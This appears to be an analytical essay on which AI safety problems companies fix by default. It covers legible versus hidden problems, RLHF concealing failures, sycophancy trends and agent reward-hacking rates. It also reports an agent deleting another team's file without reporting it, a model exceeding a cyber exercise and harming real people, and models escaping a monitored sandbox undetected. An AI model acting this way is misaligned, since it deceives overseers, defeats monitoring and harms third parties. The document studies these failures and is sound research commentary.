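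Better alignment could hasten a disaster even if AI systems did exactly what their users wanted. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power superhuman AI would give people, including the power to make biological weapons. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can use the same techniques to build models that comply. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

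Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) turned the worry into a rule for choosing research. If company leaders and policymakers can see that a problem is unsolved, they are unlikely to allow the release of a system that has it. Solving that problem removes a reason to delay the release, while problems they can't see remain. Work on highly legible problems may therefore have little value or even do harm. Dai thinks making hidden problems legible is the most important work, and almost as good as solving them.

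The table uses invented numbers to show how much this depends on leaders' willingness to wait. Without extra work, researchers solve the visible problems in year 5 and a hidden one in year 8. "Exposure" is the number of years people use the system before researchers solve the problem.

| Extra work | Release date if leaders wait for visible problems | Exposure to hidden problem | Exposure to visible problems if release is in year 3 regardless | Exposure to hidden problem if release is in year 3 regardless |
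|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Solve visible problems a year sooner | Year 4 | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years |
| Solve hidden problem a year sooner | Year 5 | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Make hidden problem visible | Year 8 | 0 years | 2 years | 5 years |

If leaders delay release until the visible problems are solved, solving those problems sooner adds a year of exposure to the hidden one, as Dai fears. If competition fixes the release date, solving them sooner only helps, and making the hidden problem visible achieves nothing unless it also attracts people to solve it.

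Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies under competitive pressure to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument could be limited to whichever safety problems do delay a release, such as a model helping terrorists or saying it wants to cause human extinction.

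That makes the argument more plausible but also much narrower. It fits RLHF fairly well, because RLHF suppresses the kind of answer that can stop a company from releasing a chatbot, but it fits other work less well. Dai had the idea after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A reader replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because of flaws in the document describing how it should behave. If Carlsmith improved that document, the model would behave better without any change to its release date.

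Another reply, from Christiano's defence, is that work on a visible problem can be a step towards solving a hidden one. Dai acknowledged this but questioned how promising the existing approaches to scalable oversight were, and asked whether Christiano should work on problems even less visible than scalable oversight. A reader added that problems often become easier to study as they become visible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments. Abandoning a problem at that point could mean leaving just when progress had become possible. Trying to solve a problem that is only partly visible may also be a good way to get others to notice it.

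Working on obscure problems also risks wasting effort on ones that do not matter. A reader suspected that many of them are neglected for good reason, and asked for examples that had once seemed obscure and later proved important. Dai had left out examples because readers would probably dismiss any problem they couldn't yet see, but later published a list. Many of its entries are philosophical, and the reader thought people could postpone most such questions if they first built an AI that let them correct it. The reader also argued that the longer a problem goes without anyone explaining how it could cause a catastrophe, the more likely it is to be harmless.

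This is a reasonable test, although a real danger that nobody had yet explained would fail it. It also gives someone working on an obscure problem a useful first task, which is to describe a specific way that leaving it unsolved would lead to disaster. That is close to what Dai wants researchers to do anyway.

### Failures that RLHF may conceal

Wentworth was less worried that progress on visible problems would make leaders overconfident. In reply to Dai, he said he was suspicious of arguments that people shouldn't do something good because others might respond badly. His own objection was that the methods people use on visible problems often make the hidden ones worse, and his main example was RLHF.

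Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also stop the program from reporting others. Customers still suffer from those faults, but the executive no longer knows about them. RLHF similarly rewards work whose faults the raters overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so it appeared to be holding the ball. Training favoured whatever fooled the raters, so the system did not need to be very capable or to intend any deception.

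If Wentworth is right, RLHF could do harm without bringing any release forward. It would remove the early warnings on which Shah's optimism depends.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF for comparison. They can also let less able raters train a model and have more able raters check the results. RLHF helps by producing realistic cases of models misleading their overseers, which researchers need in order to study the problem. He also expected that without RLHF, developers would hide the same symptoms with cruder fixes.

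These checks would expose some of the failures that worry Wentworth, but only if somebody pays for better judges, and companies have little commercial incentive to do so. Work on the checks is therefore less likely to duplicate companies' own work than research on making RLHF produce more popular answers. The checks also become harder to do as models improve, because eventually no human judge will be reliably better than the raters the models have learned to fool.

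## Checking forecasts against what companies have fixed

Companies had several years to fix the faults of chatbots and AI agents by December 2026, so some forecasts about what they would solve by default can now be checked, but many are too vague. Shah's 2019 forecast had no measure or deadline. Critch's scores for 2030 have a date, but they are one person's judgment of how neglected each field will be. A checkable forecast specifies a failure, a way to measure it, the level that counts as solved, the companies it covers and a date.

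Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, ran a check of this kind on 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, the oldest from July 2024 and the newest from September 2026, and fitted a trend to the results. Then they compared the effect at the end of September 2026 with the original one:

relative effect = effect in current models ÷ effect in the original paper

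A finding counted as expired if the result was 0.2 or less. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability. In 2023, for example, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent a citation. The findings that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgment, and the tendency of AI judges to favour their own writing had increased. A 2023 prediction that companies would fix "the known faults of chatbots" was therefore right about some faults and wrong about others.

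### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later. Users had complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even plainly harmful ones, which researchers call sycophancy. According to Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on users' momentary like-or-dislike ratings in training. People tend to rate pleasing answers highly, so the model learned to please them instead of helping them. This is a mild case of the problem Shah described in 2021, in which the people giving feedback reward the wrong thing.

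OpenAI could act quickly because customers saw the fault themselves and the company still had the previous version. But restoring it doesn't remove the temptation to train on ratings that reward flattery. Whether the company solved the problem depends on how later models behave.

Newer models give in to social pressure less often on one measure. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a study that put 38 models under social pressure for four turns of conversation. In one scene the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous, and in another the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave in 23% of the time. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 data, more capable models echoed users more, which would have suggested the opposite trend, although the two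 tests measure somewhat different things.

Queen and Zou's results were more mixed. Six of their eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But models had become more likely to adjust their praise to what the user already preferred. A likely reason is that people get annoyed when a chatbot drops a correct answer, while few complain about praise for something they like. If so, companies have a commercial incentive to remove only the flattery that customers dislike. Neither study tested this explanation, but it is a good reason to forecast the sycophancy that users dislike separately from the sycophancy they like.

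### Cheating on tasks

Companies have a more direct reason to stop AI agents from cheating, because customers pay for the work those agents do. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the checks on a task without doing what the task was for. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

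The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
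| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A forecast that at least one company would get cheating below 5% by the end of 2026 would have been correct, but a forecast that every major company would do so would have been badly wrong. All of these companies want customers to trust their agents, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so this commercial incentive had not been enough to produce similar rates by then. The low rates show that a large reduction is possible. Competitors may copy it once customers start comparing scores, in which case the forecast for every company could be closer to correct for 2028.

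How much each company cares about safety does not easily explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, but Google DeepMind, which has had a team working on the safety of advanced AI for many years, made the model with the highest rate. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan reported on six days apart, also differ by more than a factor of two. Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's team, gave a possible reason in an interview with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. He said that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects. A company therefore needs low rates over several releases before anyone can say it has solved the problem.

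The incentive also applies only to cheating that someone detects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026 that cheating could mislead users on tasks where success is hard to verify, and that more capable models might try harder to hide it. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore builds loopholes into the tasks so that a program can check whether an agent used one.

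Cheating rates measured on single agents can also understate cheating in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A company could therefore fix cheating in the product it tests and sells while customers who combine many agents still encounter it. Critch expected companies to neglect harms of this kind, where it is hard to say whose system is at fault.

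### Models that suspect a test

The checks on flattery and cheating rely on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens that assumption. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

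A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to testing whether behavior changed. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look inside the model during a test, and an AI judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and cheema complains that Anthropic estimated neither.

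Simple arithmetic shows why the size matters:

measured rate = (share of runs with suspicion × misbehaviour with suspicion) + (share without × misbehaviour without)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 25% of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate is 0.96 × 0% + 0.04 × 25% = 1%. If ordinary work rarely looks like a test, the rate in use could be close to 25%. If suspicion doesn't change how the model behaves, the measured rate is accurate. The 0% and 25% rates are invented, because nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

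Models can also behave worse when they suspect that a situation isn't real. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

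Newer models behaved better, but evaluation awareness makes it harder to check a forecast against that improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. If awareness caused it, the fault may remain when the model is in real use.

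Companies have little commercial incentive to stop models from recognising tests. Few customers would pay for a model that can't recognise a test, and a model that behaves well whenever its situation resembles one improves its developer's published results. Companies have some reason to work on the problem because they need accurate results for their own decisions. So far the trend is in the wrong direction. In May 2026 AISI predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

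凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, gives the example of a test in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

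### The default that nobody observes

Even a clear, lasting fix does not prove that companies would have made it by default. People worried about catastrophe have worked inside the leading companies from the start, so nobody can observe what those companies would have done without them. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on the technical work that makes AI systems safe. He also said that DeepMind did not need such a team and funds one because it cares.

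Failures are therefore more informative than fixes. If a problem remains unsolved despite the work of safety teams, it would probably be unsolved without them too. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. That is strong evidence against the view that companies would have solved both by then without safety teams. OpenAI's low cheating rate is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because we don't know how much of it is due to people who joined the company out of concern about AI risk.

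The history of a fix can help show whether companies would have made it by default. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because customers complained, so a company without any safety researchers might well have done the same. The case for a default is weaker for AI control. Delaney and colleagues correctly expected companies to adopt it if outsiders showed that it was promising, but the outcome depended on that outside work. Shah later told Wiblin that control work by Redwood Research, an outside safety group, was probably the external research most useful to Google DeepMind. The company had always planned to monitor its systems, but Redwood showed it how to evaluate whether monitoring works. Shah expected that, in the medium term, the main case for Gemini's safety against misalignment would rest on control.

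Comparing companies is another partial substitute for observing what would have happened without safety teams. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test, as one would expect if safety teams matter. But these developers also have different amounts of money and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of these companies can read published safety research.

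### Known fixes that wait

A problem can also remain unfixed after someone has found a solution. Shah described this to Wiblin as the normal situation at Google DeepMind. Gemini has a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and must satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, such as following instructions, running quickly, speaking many languages and behaving safely. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly worsen performance on any of the other constraints, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't fix everything.

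Shah said that his team has plenty of ideas and increasingly needs people who will take an obvious improvement and get it into the product. This calls for more software engineering and less original research. When several good remedies are already waiting, inventing another may add little to the chance of a solution, while an engineer who gets one of them into Gemini could add a lot. Someone who judges by the number of papers would think this work is crowded, because papers on the remedies already exist.

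Outsiders can't change Gemini, but they can make a change easier to adopt. Shah believes AI companies do care, but he advises outsiders to think of them as apathetic because everyone there is busy. A proposal should spell out what the company has to do and show that the change won't conflict with its other constraints. Outside researchers may therefore do more good by checking whether a known remedy has side effects than by designing a new one.

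Researchers may also change their minds about a remedy before anyone applies it. Two or three years before the interview, some safety researchers wanted to add more alignment papers to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Shah said that opinion had since moved towards removing such papers, partly because a misaligned model could use them to learn how to evade its developers' precautions.

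### Research that AI can do

AI systems may come to do much of the alignment research, which would change the forecast for every problem they can work on. They will probably do best on problems where failure can be measured, because an agent can then try a method, check the score and try again. An agent choosing which problems to work on gets no such quick feedback.

Shah expected automation to help alignment about as much as it helps capabilities research. He told Wiblin that much of alignment now consists of finding what goes wrong in current models and fixing it with ordinary machine learning, so an AI system that speeds up capabilities research should also speed up alignment, provided companies devote the computing power to it. He acknowledged that the two still differ a good deal, but expected the differences to be fairly small by the time AI systems can do such research on their own.

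If he is right, a person who spends three years lowering a well-defined score for sycophancy may duplicate what AI agents could soon do in much less time. People can add more by working out which failures matter and how to measure them. They also need to check the agents' results, because an agent searching for a better score may find a method that makes a model behave well only on inputs that look like tests. Someone must still show that a method tested on small models works on large ones, and then get it into a product.

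Governance may need people even more. Shah doubted that AI systems built to speed up technical research would speed up lawmaking and institution-building as much, because that work takes different skills and the people who do it may not want to hand it to AI. He said finding ways to accelerate governance was one of the two things he would do if he had to change careers.
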